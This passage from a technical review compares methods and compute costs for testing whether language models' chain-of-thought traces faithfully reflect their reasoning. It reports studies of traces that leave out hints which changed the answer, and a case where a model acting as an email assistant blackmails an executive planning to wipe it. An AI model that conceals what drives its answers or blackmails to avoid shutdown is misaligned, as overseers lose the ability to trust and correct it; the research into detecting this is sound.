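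Bentham and colleagues then corrected for small models' tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with or without a trace, so it looks unfaithful. They compared how often the trace changed the answer with how often shuffling the options did. After this correction, the small models looked much more faithful, and accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in a score meant to measure faithfulness (R² = 0.74).

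The score could still be right, because a capable model may not depend on its trace. Bentham and colleagues leave open whether larger models are less faithful or whether current methods can't detect their faithfulness. Either way, the score is a poor basis for comparing models of different ability. Unlearning may have a similar weakness, since it also measures whether answers change, and a confident model's answers are probably harder to change.

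In the human-labelled traces that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, by contrast, unfaithfulness was much more common when the answer was wrong. A metric that tracks accuracy can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on whether it is used to compare models or individual traces. For individual traces, it helps to separate those with right answers from those with wrong ones, which takes almost no computation when the right answers are known. Among traces with correct answers, metric-based detectors did modestly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

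### Traces that leave out a hint

Hint-based tests check whether a trace mentions something known to have influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava told models that a Stanford professor favoured an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked. They kept the cases where the model switched to that option and had a judge model decide whether the trace mentioned the hint. They also tried two less obvious hints, an answer in the prompt's metadata and black squares next to the suggested option. The test requires only a second trace and a call to the judge, so it should take far less computation than CC-SHAP or unlearning.

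At least 80% of the traces failed the hint test in every combination of three small models, three datasets and three hints. Many of these traces passed other tests. More than 20% passed the filler-token test in many settings, and up to 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B when the filler was black squares. At least half of the Llama traces that could be evaluated by unlearning passed that test in every setting. Gemma-3-4B passed the filler-token test more often than Llama and the unlearning test less often, so which model looks more faithful depends on the test.

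The judge detected only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually did so. Some traces may have failed only because the judge missed the mention, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on traces that contained none of the hint's words. Their findings stayed the same.

The paper argues that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It supports this by sampling 128 traces per question and estimating the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With Gemma and the professor's hint, that chance was close to 0.9 for 16 traces. The paper attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment varied the number of traces, not their length. A high chance across 16 traces is also compatible with a low chance for each one. If every trace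 had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but someone who read a single trace would miss the hint 87% of the time.

Another argument comes from swapping traces between prompts. Suppose the answer suggested by a hint has a probability of 0.10 when the model sees the original question and its original trace. Adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.30, so the hint's direct effect is 0.20. Keeping the original question but inserting the trace written under the hint raises it to 0.45, so the effect through the trace is 0.35. Once both traces exist, computing each probability takes one forward pass.

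With the professor's hint, the effect through the trace was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, although none of these traces mentioned the hint. The traces therefore affected the answers, but this doesn't prove they were honest accounts. If the hint settled the answer and the model then wrote an argument for it, the argument would still be persuasive when the model read it without the hint.

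A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, also argues that such traces are often not purely after-the-fact justifications. It suggests that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help them solve the problem. This is plausible, but someone who relies on traces to find out what influenced an answer still wouldn't learn about the hint.

### Different tests, different properties

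The tests may all be right despite these disagreements, because they measure different properties, and a trace can have any one of them without the others. The filler-token test measures whether the answer depends on having the trace in view. Unlearning measures whether the model's weights contain the content of a step and whether the model uses that content when there is no trace. Hint-based tests measure whether the model reports a known influence, and CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input.

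Unlearning can evaluate a trace only if the model gives the same answer without it. Such traces will nearly always fail the yes-or-no filler-token test, so the pass rates in the hint experiments describe largely separate groups of traces. A costlier test can't serve as the standard for a less costly one when they are designed to detect different things, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is currently a gold standard.

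Unlearning may not accurately measure even the property it is designed to test. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models unlearn either irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled. Neither should reveal anything about the reasoning in a trace, but both produced substantial faithfulness scores, so some of the score must come from side effects of the training. Researchers could estimate how much by running one such control for every step, but this would double the number of training runs.

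## How does evaluation cost grow with the length of a trace?

The times in the previous sections come from traces of about four to nine sentences, but models trained to reason at length often write thousands of tokens before they answer. When a trace is ten times as long, cutting it short after every step takes about ten times as much computation, while sampling new continuations from every step takes about 100 times as much. Longer traces also need more precise sampling, because with more steps, at least one is more likely to look important by chance.

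### Resampling every sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses rollouts to measure how much each sentence of a trace affects the final answer. In one example, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, which usually leads it to the right answer.

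To measure the effect of a sentence, they generate 100 rollouts that start just before it, so that the model writes a replacement and everything after it. They generate another 100 that start just after the original sentence. Then they compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)],

where P(a) is the share of rollouts without the sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that 60% of rollouts without the sentence end in 19 and 40% in 20, and that the sentence changes these shares to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

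This takes about 100 rollouts per sentence rather than 200, because the rollouts that start after sentence 13 are also the ones that start before sentence 14.

Some replacements mean almost the same as the original. If the model writes "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", we learn little from the rollout about what happens without that idea. Bogdan and colleagues keep only the rollouts whose replacement differs enough in meaning, which they measure with a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain. If only a tenth of the replacements differ enough, it takes 1,000 rollouts to get 100 usable ones.

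Du and colleagues' definition doesn't need this filter. They measure how much a step changes the model's prospects compared with whatever it would otherwise have written, so a calculation that the model would repeat in every rollout has no effect, even if getting it wrong would change the answer. A low score can therefore mean that a step is unnecessary or that the model was certain to write it.

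Bogdan and colleagues also tried a shortcut called early answering, in which they forced the model to answer 100 times after each sentence. Each answer needs only a few new tokens. But a forced answer depends on what the model has already worked out, and a sentence can matter because of what it leads the model to do next. Sentence 13, the most influential in the trace, leads the model to convert the number, but the model hasn't calculated anything by then, so early answering misses the sentence's influence.

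Calculations also had the largest effects with forced answers, whereas sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more with resampling. The same pattern appeared in a second model, probably because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow it. Forcing an answer is therefore a poor way to find the sentence that set a trace's direction, though it is still a reasonable way to find out when the trace contains enough to answer the question.

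### When a deleted idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't keep its idea out of the rest of the trace. A rollout might begin with something other than the decimal conversion but include it three sentences later. The filter checks only the replacement, so it would count this rollout as one without the idea. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, which keeps a rollout only if no sentence from the starting point onwards resembles the deleted one.

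Resilience measures how hard an idea is to remove. After resampling from a sentence, the method finds that sentence's closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, the method resamples again from there, and it continues until the idea no longer reappears or it reaches a limit. The resilience score is the number of times the idea reappeared.

The strict measure takes a lot of compute when ideas are resilient. If each new continuation has an 80% chance of bringing the idea back, it takes an average of five attempts to get one rollout without it, and 500 to get 100. If each attempt starts where the idea reappeared, later attempts are shorter, so the amount of generated text grows by less than a factor of five.

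The extra sampling changed Macar and colleagues' results. They studied traces in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, then decides to blackmail the executive. The original measure gave all types of sentence roughly equal importance. Under the strict measure, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about the model's own survival had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is compatible with no effect. Those statements also disappeared after one to four resampling attempts.

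The result for survival statements is more informative than the result for plans. A rollout in which the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, so removing every trace of the plan nearly removes the outcome, and planning sentences are almost guaranteed a high score. Survival statements are not tied to the outcome in this way, because a model can decide on blackmail without mentioning its survival.

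### What growth classes leave out

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares tests by how their running time grows. In its notation, O(L) means the time is roughly proportional to L, the number of steps in the trace. R is the number of rollouts per step, m the number of tokens examined per step, and n the number of input tokens.

| Growth | Tests |
|---|---|
| O(1), constant | Corruption tests, hint-based tests, Δp |
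| O(L) | Corrupting each step in turn (NLDD), unlearning |
| O(L·R) | Resampling |
| O(L·m) | Tracing circuits inside the model for each step |
| O(n) | CC-LIME |
| O(2ⁿ) | CC-SHAP |

Δp, the paper's own test, finds the internal features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after its trace. It then removes those features and measures how much the probability of the answer falls.

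These classes are a poor guide to which test takes longest. NLDD and unlearning are both O(L), but NLDD needs at most six forward passes per trace, while unlearning took 20 minutes per example in Sun and colleagues' timings. CC-SHAP took only five minutes, although it is in the worst class. That class applies only to exact Shapley values. Corruption tests are O(1) only if the researcher makes a single change. Lanham and colleagues cut the trace after every sentence, which makes early answering O(L).

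Evaluation can be slow even when its running time doesn't grow with the length of the trace. Measuring Δp for a single layer of a model takes about 15 seconds on a workstation card. The paper recommends reporting either the highest value or the average over all layers, and both require testing every layer. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, that would take about ten minutes per example if the layers shared no computation.

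For long traces, the main omission is the length of each pass. The classes also don't separate reading from writing.

*ProcessLight* (2026), which trains a language model to control traffic lights, shows that the number of calls can be a misleading measure of cost. To score reasoning steps, it hides each of six steps in turn and has a 3-billion-parameter model reread the response. For 3,000 prompts, this took 21,000 calls with 57.8 million input tokens and no output, and cost $1.20. Another stage made only 3,000 calls but cost $9.10, because it used a much larger model that had to generate text. Step scoring therefore made up 87.5% of the two stages' calls but less than 12% of their cost.

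### Counting tokens

Suppose a trace has T tokens in steps of s tokens each, and a researcher generates R rollouts from the start of every step. There are T/s starting points. If each rollout is as long as the part of the trace it replaces, rollouts from the first step have T tokens, those from the last have s, and the average is about T/2. The total number of generated tokens is therefore about

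R × (T/s) × (T/2) = RT²/(2s).

With 25-token steps and 100 rollouts per step, a 1,000-token trace requires about 2 million generated tokens, or 2,000 times the length of the trace. A 10,000-token trace requires about 200 million, or 20,000 times its length. The number of rollouts rises tenfold, from 4,000 to 40,000, and each rollout is also ten times as long on average. O(L·R) includes only the increase in the number of rollouts.

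Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate their costs in much the same way. They sample N continuations at every s-th token of a K-token trace, which takes N(⌈K/s⌉ + 1) rollouts, and assume that the length of each continuation is proportional to the remaining length of the trace.

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Resampling a trace of that length at every sentence would take about 14,400 rollouts and 30 million tokens. Twenty such traces would need about 600 million tokens. The actual total would be closer to 700 million because the traces varied in length and the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the length, so long traces raise the total more than short ones lower it.

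The time needed to generate 30 million tokens depends mostly on batching. By the approximations given earlier, an A100 running a 14-billion-parameter model would take nearly five days to generate them one rollout at a time, or about 45 minutes with batches large enough to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Real software takes somewhere between these two times.

Early answering scales much better because it needs no continuations. The model reads the trace once, and the software reuses the stored computation for every prefix. If each test adds a 10-token prompt for the answer, the total is T + 10T/s tokens, which is proportional to T. Without this reuse, the model would reread the trace up to each cut, which again takes about T²/(2s) tokens.

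*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses similar short probes to choose where to branch a trace during training. Because the probes have a fixed length and the method limits their number, their share of the compute approaches zero as the rollouts get longer.

Deleting each step and rescoring the answer takes more compute than early answering and less than resampling. Even with prefix reuse, the model has to reprocess everything after the deleted step, which averages about T/2 tokens for each of T/s deletions, or T²/(2s) in total. The token count still grows with the square of the trace length, but it is a hundredth of the count for resampling with 100 rollouts, and the model only processes these tokens rather than generating them.

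| Test at every 25-token step | 1,000-token trace | 10,000-token trace | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering with prefix reuse | 1,400 tokens | 14,000 tokens | Reading |
| Deleting each step and rescoring | 20,000 tokens | 2 million tokens | Reading |
| Resampling with 100 rollouts | 2 million tokens | 200 million tokens | Writing |

### How far the estimate holds

The least certain assumption is that rollouts are as long as the text they replace. If they are on average 30% longer, the cost is 30% higher. Rollouts from an unusually long trace will probably be shorter than the text they replace, because a fresh attempt at the same question tends to have a more typical length. Variation in step length matters less, because the total cost depends mainly on the number of starting points and the average length of the text remaining after each one.

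The growth is quadratic only because longer traces have more steps to test. If a researcher always resamples from 20 evenly spaced points, the rollouts use about 10RT tokens in total, which is linear in T. For a 10,000-token trace with 100 rollouts per point, that is 10 million tokens instead of 200 million, but each interval covers 500 tokens.

Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the model settled on an answer, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts agreeing. If a model settles halfway through a trace, stopping there removes half of the starting points but only a quarter of the generated tokens, because rollouts from later sentences are shorter.

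The token count also leaves out some of the compute that long texts need. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention, and the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token doesn't include these comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, attending to one earlier token takes about 4 × 32 × 4,096 operations, or half a million. The rest of the model takes about 16 billion operations per token, so attention adds little to the total for short texts.

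When a researcher resamples from every step, the average generated token is preceded by about two thirds of the trace's length. By this estimate, attention adds about 2% to the arithmetic for a 1,000-token trace and 22% for a 10,000-token trace. For a 100,000-token trace, it would more than triple the total. The arithmetic for attention grows with the cube of the trace's length.

Memory can become a problem sooner. The 24-gigabyte card in Anwar and Keshvadi's calculation had room for 15 separate requests of 4,096 tokens, but it would hold only six requests of 10,000 tokens. Sharing a prefix saves the least memory for rollouts that start early in the trace, which are also the longest. Longer traces therefore have to run in smaller batches, so evaluation time grows faster than token count.

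### The cost of precision

A rollout either ends in a particular answer or doesn't, so an estimate of that answer's probability p from R rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 rollouts and 0.18 with 8. As with Shapley estimates, halving the error takes four times as many samples, which would raise the total for the 10,000-token example from 200 million tokens to 800 million.

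The effect of a step is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is about 1.4 times that of either one. Du and colleagues calculated that detecting a change of 0.1 takes 392 rollouts per point. With that many rollouts, evaluating a 10,000-token trace would require about 784 million tokens.

Neighbouring estimates also share rollouts, so their errors are linked. If sampling error raises the estimate after step 7 by 0.1, step 7 looks more helpful than it is and step 8 looks more harmful.

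*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the step where a trace goes wrong, and reduces computation by testing mostly every second step, with 8 rollouts at most points and 16 at some. Using 8 rollouts at every second step would take about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed for 100 at every step. But a model that still has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer will fail in all 8 rollouts 43% of the time. The study reports that estimates of zero are common and that later steps can have higher estimates, so a zero doesn't show that the trace was beyond recovery.

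Testing many steps also produces false positives. With the usual 5% threshold, a 400-step trace in which no step had any effect would produce about 20 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives below 5%. With 100 rollouts per point and probabilities near 0.5, the correction raises the smallest significant difference from 0.14 to 0.27. Lowering it to 0.14 again would take nearly four times as many rollouts.

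Correcting for multiple tests further increases the compute needed for long traces. A 1,000-token trace has 40 tests to correct for, and a 10,000-token trace has 400. For a difference of the same size to remain significant, the longer trace needs about 40% more rollouts per point, so evaluating it takes about 140 times as much compute rather than 100 times.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, test every token instead of every step, so their number of comparisons is much larger. They look for tokens that sharply reduce the chance of a correct answer. In one trace, the model factorizes 1,092 and writes a second 7 where it should have written a 3, and most continuations from there are wrong. With 64 rollouts per position, they count a fall as a cliff if it exceeds

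0.1 + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/64 + p₂(1 − p₂)/64],

where p₁ and p₂ are the estimated probabilities before and after the token.

The second term alone would produce false positives at about 5% of tokens, or 50 in a 1,000-token trace. With the extra 0.1, the rate is about 0.3% where the true probability is 0.5, and much lower where it is close to 0 or 1. Some of the cliffs could still be noise, so Ko and colleagues checked them with new rollouts. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first cliff and 23% when it restarted just after. This is good evidence that the cliffs are mostly real. The new rollouts also give a fairer estimate of the size of the drop, because the largest drops in the original measurements are partly due to unlucky samples.

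KL divergence can't be negative, so random differences between the two samples push it upwards. If a sentence has no effect and the rollouts end in k different answers, the average divergence between two samples of R rollouts is still roughly (k − 1)/R. For five answers and 100 rollouts, that is 0.04. If the filter for meaning leaves only 10 rollouts without the sentence, the average is about 0.22.

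This bias doesn't seem to explain Bogdan and colleagues' main finding. Calculation sentences scored lower than planning sentences, even though the bias should have inflated their scores the most. Their replacements were among the least likely to differ in meaning, so they had fewer usable rollouts.

### Smaller and narrower studies

The compute needed for resampling affects which traces researchers study as well as how many. Bogdan and colleagues used 20 traces per model, from ten problems that their main model solved between 25 and 75% of the time. Choosing such problems makes sense because resampling can't show what changes an answer that never varies, but the results may not apply to problems that the model nearly always gets right.

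Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it needs, and they consider it better suited to research than to monitoring models as they run. In one experiment, a model read résumés and decided whether to offer an interview. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and applicant name, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This takes about five times as many rollouts as resampling a single trace 100 times per sentence, but it covers 500 traces. The averages can show that describing an applicant as overqualified tends to lead to a rejection, but they give almost no information about any particular trace.

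Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of A100 time to test 1,610 traces, one for each combination of seven models and 230 problems. That is about two and a half hours per trace, for models with at most 8 billion parameters. They had already reduced the work by sampling 100 problems from each of two larger datasets and by stopping once the estimated chance of success had stayed at zero for 20 tokens. They released the rollouts so that others could study them without repeating the computation.

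Studies with shorter traces can cover more models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues resampled traces from 16 models on four sets of questions. The average trace had 240 tokens among the combinations of model and task that they selected for high accuracy. Resampling a trace of that length with 100 rollouts every 25 tokens requires generating about 115,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the total for a 10,000-token trace. Comparing many models is therefore easiest with short traces, which least resemble those of current reasoning models.

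Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, had nearly 2,000 labelled traces on maths problems, with 277,534 steps, but used resampling on only ten questions. They replaced each step they tested with one that didn't fit the reasoning, then generated the rest of the trace again several times. They counted a step as necessary if the answer then usually became wrong. They found many steps that the model could do without, but acknowledge that the sample was small.

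They don't give cost as the reason for stopping at ten questions, though cost is an obvious obstacle. Most of their traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and averaged 139 steps per trace. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, averaged 431. If its steps are as long as DeepSeek-R1's, resampling one of its traces at every step would take almost ten times as many tokens.

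## Can a few forward passes replace resampling?

On current evidence, methods that use only forward passes can't replace resampling. Most of them take a trace the model has already written, hide or delete part of it, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how the model's probabilities change. Testing every step this way can take about a hundredth of the tokens that resampling takes, and the model only has to process those tokens, not generate them. But in the one direct comparison between hiding steps (masking) and resampling them, the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some of that disagreement is expected, because the two methods measure different things.

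### Hiding one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues also tested a masking method on the 20 traces they had resampled. The method blocks attention to one sentence in every layer of the model, so that the sentence can't affect the processing of later tokens. They then run the model on the same trace again and use KL divergence to measure how much its predictions change at each later token. The average logarithm of these values over a later sentence measures how much that sentence depends on the masked one.

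Each pass scores all the later sentences at once. A trace of average length in the study needs one ordinary pass and 144 altered ones. Across these passes, the model reads about 300,000 tokens if the software reuses stored computation.

In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, the method linked sentences that were far apart. Sentence 12, which introduces a recheck of the model's first answer of 20, strongly affected sentence 43, which notes that the answer is now 19. It also affected sentence 66, which explains that leading zeros don't count.

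To check the masking scores, Bogdan and colleagues used their rollouts to estimate how much each sentence changes the chance that a later sentence appears in some form. For example, if the model rechecks its arithmetic in 70% of rollouts that contain a given sentence and 40% of those that don't, the effect is 0.30. The masking scores correlated positively with these effects in 19 of the 20 traces. The average correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

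Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and the resampling estimates are noisy. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.20. If two independent sets of rollouts gave effects that correlated at 0.5, even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate at only about 0.7 with either set. A measured correlation of 0.20 would then imply a correlation of only about 0.28 with the true effects.

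The two scores also treat negative effects differently. Resampling gives a negative score to a sentence that makes a later one less likely. Masking uses KL divergence, which measures only the size of a change, so the same sentence could rank near the top under masking and near the bottom under resampling. Another problem is that a trace with a hidden sentence is unlike anything in the model's training data, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

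They also tried a measure that needs only one pass per trace. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and some of them focus on a few earlier sentences. The average attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.20 for masking, because it concerns single sentences and the masking result concerns pairs. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets, which makes the correlation harder to interpret.

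### When the model would rewrite the missing step

A short example shows how masking and resampling can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model has to work out how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. Its trace has three steps:

1. "I'll count to 10:00, then the full hours, then the rest."
2. "That gives 20 + 180 + 15."
3. "The total is 215 minutes."

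The figures in the table are invented. The second column shows the probability of what comes next in the trace, first with the step included and then without it. For step 3, what comes next is the final answer.

| Step | Probability of what comes next | Fall in log probability | Rollouts ending in 215, before and after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.80, then 0.50 | 0.47 | 60%, then 94% | 34 points |
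| 2. Sum | 0.97, then 0.40 | 0.89 | 94%, then 96% | 2 points |
| 3. Total | 0.99, then 0.55 | 0.59 | 96%, then 99% | 3 points |

Masking ranks the sum first, while resampling ranks it last. When the sum is masked, the model has to add up the journey internally to predict "215", and it often can't. When the sum is resampled, the model has already written the plan, so it nearly always writes the same sum again.

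The plan has the smallest effect under masking because the rest of the trace already follows it. But in the rollouts that start before the plan, the model sometimes subtracts 9.40 from 13.15 as if the times were decimals. The two methods therefore rank the three steps in opposite orders.

Masking is better for testing whether the model used a calculation that appears in the trace, while resampling is better for finding the decision that led to the answer. Bogdan and colleagues discard the rollouts that repeat the original step, but that would not make resampling a good test of whether a calculation was used. If 95 of 100 rollouts repeat the same sum, the remaining five are too few for a reliable estimate.

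### One score for every pair of steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a similar method called AttriCoT. They divide the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and model the log probability of each output unit as a sum of contributions from the units before it:

ℓₜ = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ × [prompt unit s is present] + Σ βᵣₜ × [output unit r is present].

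Here ℓₜ is the average log probability per token of output unit t, and each bracket is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it isn't. The second sum covers only output units that come before t. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γₜ is the predicted value when all earlier units are missing.

To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT deletes each unit in turn, runs the model on the remaining text, and fits the equation by linear regression. A prompt of 5 sentences and an output of 40 steps need 46 passes, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The passes produce two matrices, one with 200 scores for the effects of prompt sentences on steps and one with 780 scores for the effects of earlier steps on later ones. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, and each pass takes longer on a longer trace.

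In this default version, the regression has exactly one informative deletion for each unknown, so there is nothing to average, and each coefficient is the log probability with the unit minus the log probability without it. AttriCoT is therefore leave-one-out scoring applied to every step, and it shares that method's weakness with redundant steps. If two steps contain the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, so both can look unimportant.

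The causal model can add something only when several units are missing at once. Wei and colleagues tried this by doubling the number of passes and using the extra ones to delete random pairs, which improved the results by about 1% at most.

They tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked units before each output unit, up to 20% of them, and measuring how much less likely that output unit became. A larger area under the resulting curve counts as a better ranking. These are the areas on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for four reasoning models:

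| Method | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, twice the passes | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| KL divergence, as in sentence masking | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best result from prompting a model to rank the units | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention shortcut | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

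AttriCoT beat the KL method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where the difference was well within the margin of error.

Much of this lead comes from the design of the test. AttriCoT ranks units by the same deletion effect that the test measures, which gives it the same kind of advantage that word omission has when judged by comprehensiveness. The KL version in this comparison also deleted text instead of blocking attention, so both methods used the same kind of altered traces and differed mainly in how they scored the change. Wei and colleagues did not compare either method with resampling.

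The attention shortcut in the last row of the table needs only one full pass. For each deletion, it recomputes the attention in one layer and skips most later layers. Its scores were only 35 to 51% of AttriCoT's, even though Wei and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. Using much less than one full pass per step therefore made the rankings much worse, at least with this shortcut.

### One masked pass per span during training

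In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) measured how much these passes add in practice. They trained models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Standard methods give every token in a solution equal credit. Khandoga and colleagues instead replaced each calculation or sentence with padding tokens, measured the fall in the answer's log probability, and gave more credit to the spans whose replacement lowered it most.

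This increased training time by 32%, 43% and 74% for the three models on one L40S graphics card, with an average of five to seven spans per solution. Resampling would have taken far longer, because even ten rollouts from each of six spans would require the model to write about 30 times as much text as the original solution.

The masked passes were slower than expected, given how much faster a model reads text than writes it. For the model with the largest overhead, they took 36 seconds per training step, compared with 42 seconds for generating the solutions. Khandoga and colleagues estimate that with better batching, the passes could use the graphics card two to three times as efficiently.

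The scores contain some useful information. Qwen3-1.7B reached 84.3% accuracy with them, 83.4% with equal credit, and 81.9% with reversed scores, which gave unimportant spans the most credit. The order was the same for the other two models, but the final gain over equal credit was statistically significant for only one of the three. On programming problems, the method brought no consistent gain.

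Masking and resampling seem to give high scores to different kinds of steps here too. Under masking, chains of calculations made up 28.3% of the spans with the largest effects but only 2.5% of those with small effects. Sentences that set up an equation were more common among the spans with small effects. In Bogdan and colleagues' resampling results, planning sentences mattered more than calculations. The models and problems differ, but we would expect this pattern from the three-step example.

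One solution also shows the problem with repeated information. The model calculates that a diner can eat 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 of the dishes at a buffet, and this calculation had the lowest score in the solution. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that the subtraction is mechanical once the other numbers are known. Another likely reason is that the next sentence repeats the answer, so it was still available.

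Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that padding in the middle of a text is unusual input for the model, and that resampling might measure causes more cleanly, though using more compute. They did not compare the two methods.

### Scoring a whole trace with a few passes

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes metrics that score a whole trace instead of each step, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of steps. They are based on the idea that information should flow from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, not directly from the prompt to the answer.

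The entropy metric gives only the trace to a separate model and measures how uncertain that model is about the answer. Low entropy means that the trace contains enough information to settle the answer. Two masking metrics use the original model:

KL-DE = KL(answer with full attention ‖ answer with the prompt blocked)

KL-Nec = KL(answer with full attention ‖ answer with the trace blocked)

A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE, because the trace already contains everything the answer requires from the prompt, and a high KL-Nec, because the answer depends on the trace.

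The gradient metrics measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's numerical representation. Grad-DE is the share of the total sensitivity that comes from the prompt tokens, and Grad-Nec is the share that comes from the trace tokens. Computing both takes one forward and one backward pass.

The paper tests these metrics on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%, so the metrics should rank Qwen as more faithful. The difference between the two models' scores was statistically significant on every metric. The entropy and gradient metrics ranked Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher.

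KL-Nec may have failed because the hint was still in the prompt. A model that had openly discussed the hint in its trace could still use the hint to give the same answer without the trace. The metric would then count an honest trace as unnecessary.

KL-DE has a different weakness. On a model trained to repair code, it varied strongly with how certain the model was of its answer, and the relationship changed direction. Blocking the prompt also hides it only from the answer tokens. The model still read the prompt while processing the trace, so a hint could influence the answer through the trace's stored keys and values even if the trace never mentions it.

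Two models are too few to validate a metric, since a random ranking of them would be correct half the time. The two gradient results are also closely related, because the shares for the prompt, trace and answer must add up to 1.

Trace length could also explain the gradient results. Ignoring the answer, if every token had the same gradient and the prompt had 200 tokens, an 800-token trace would get 80% of the total and a 3,200-token trace would get 94%. On the five datasets that Wei and colleagues used, the same DeepSeek model wrote shorter traces than Qwen3-8B. If that was also true here, the gradient metrics would have favoured Qwen even if its traces were no more faithful.

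*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tests for hidden influences at each step. A strong language model first identifies which earlier steps logically support each step. The metric then compares the tested model's predictions given the whole preceding trace with its predictions given only the supporting steps. If the predictions differ, the tested model is using something in the trace that its stated logic doesn't account for.

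Liu and colleagues checked the metric by giving a model an answer to endorse and telling it not to mention this. The score for hidden influence on the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of maths problems, while the score for the whole trace didn't rise. When they secretly gave the model an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole trace rose from 17.7% to 18.9%. The expected score therefore rose in each test, though the second rise was small. The metric needs no rollouts, but they say it still takes a lot of computation.

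### Removing shared internal features

Δp, the test from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, changes the model's internal state but not the text. It depends on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents a recognizable concept.

The model first reads the question alone, and the autoencoder lists the features that are active just before the answer. The model then reads the question with its trace, and the autoencoder makes a second list from the same position. The test subtracts the features that appear on both lists from the model's activity in the first run and measures how far the probability of the answer falls (Δp). If it falls from 0.90 to 0.35, Δp is 0.55. Each measurement takes about 15 seconds.

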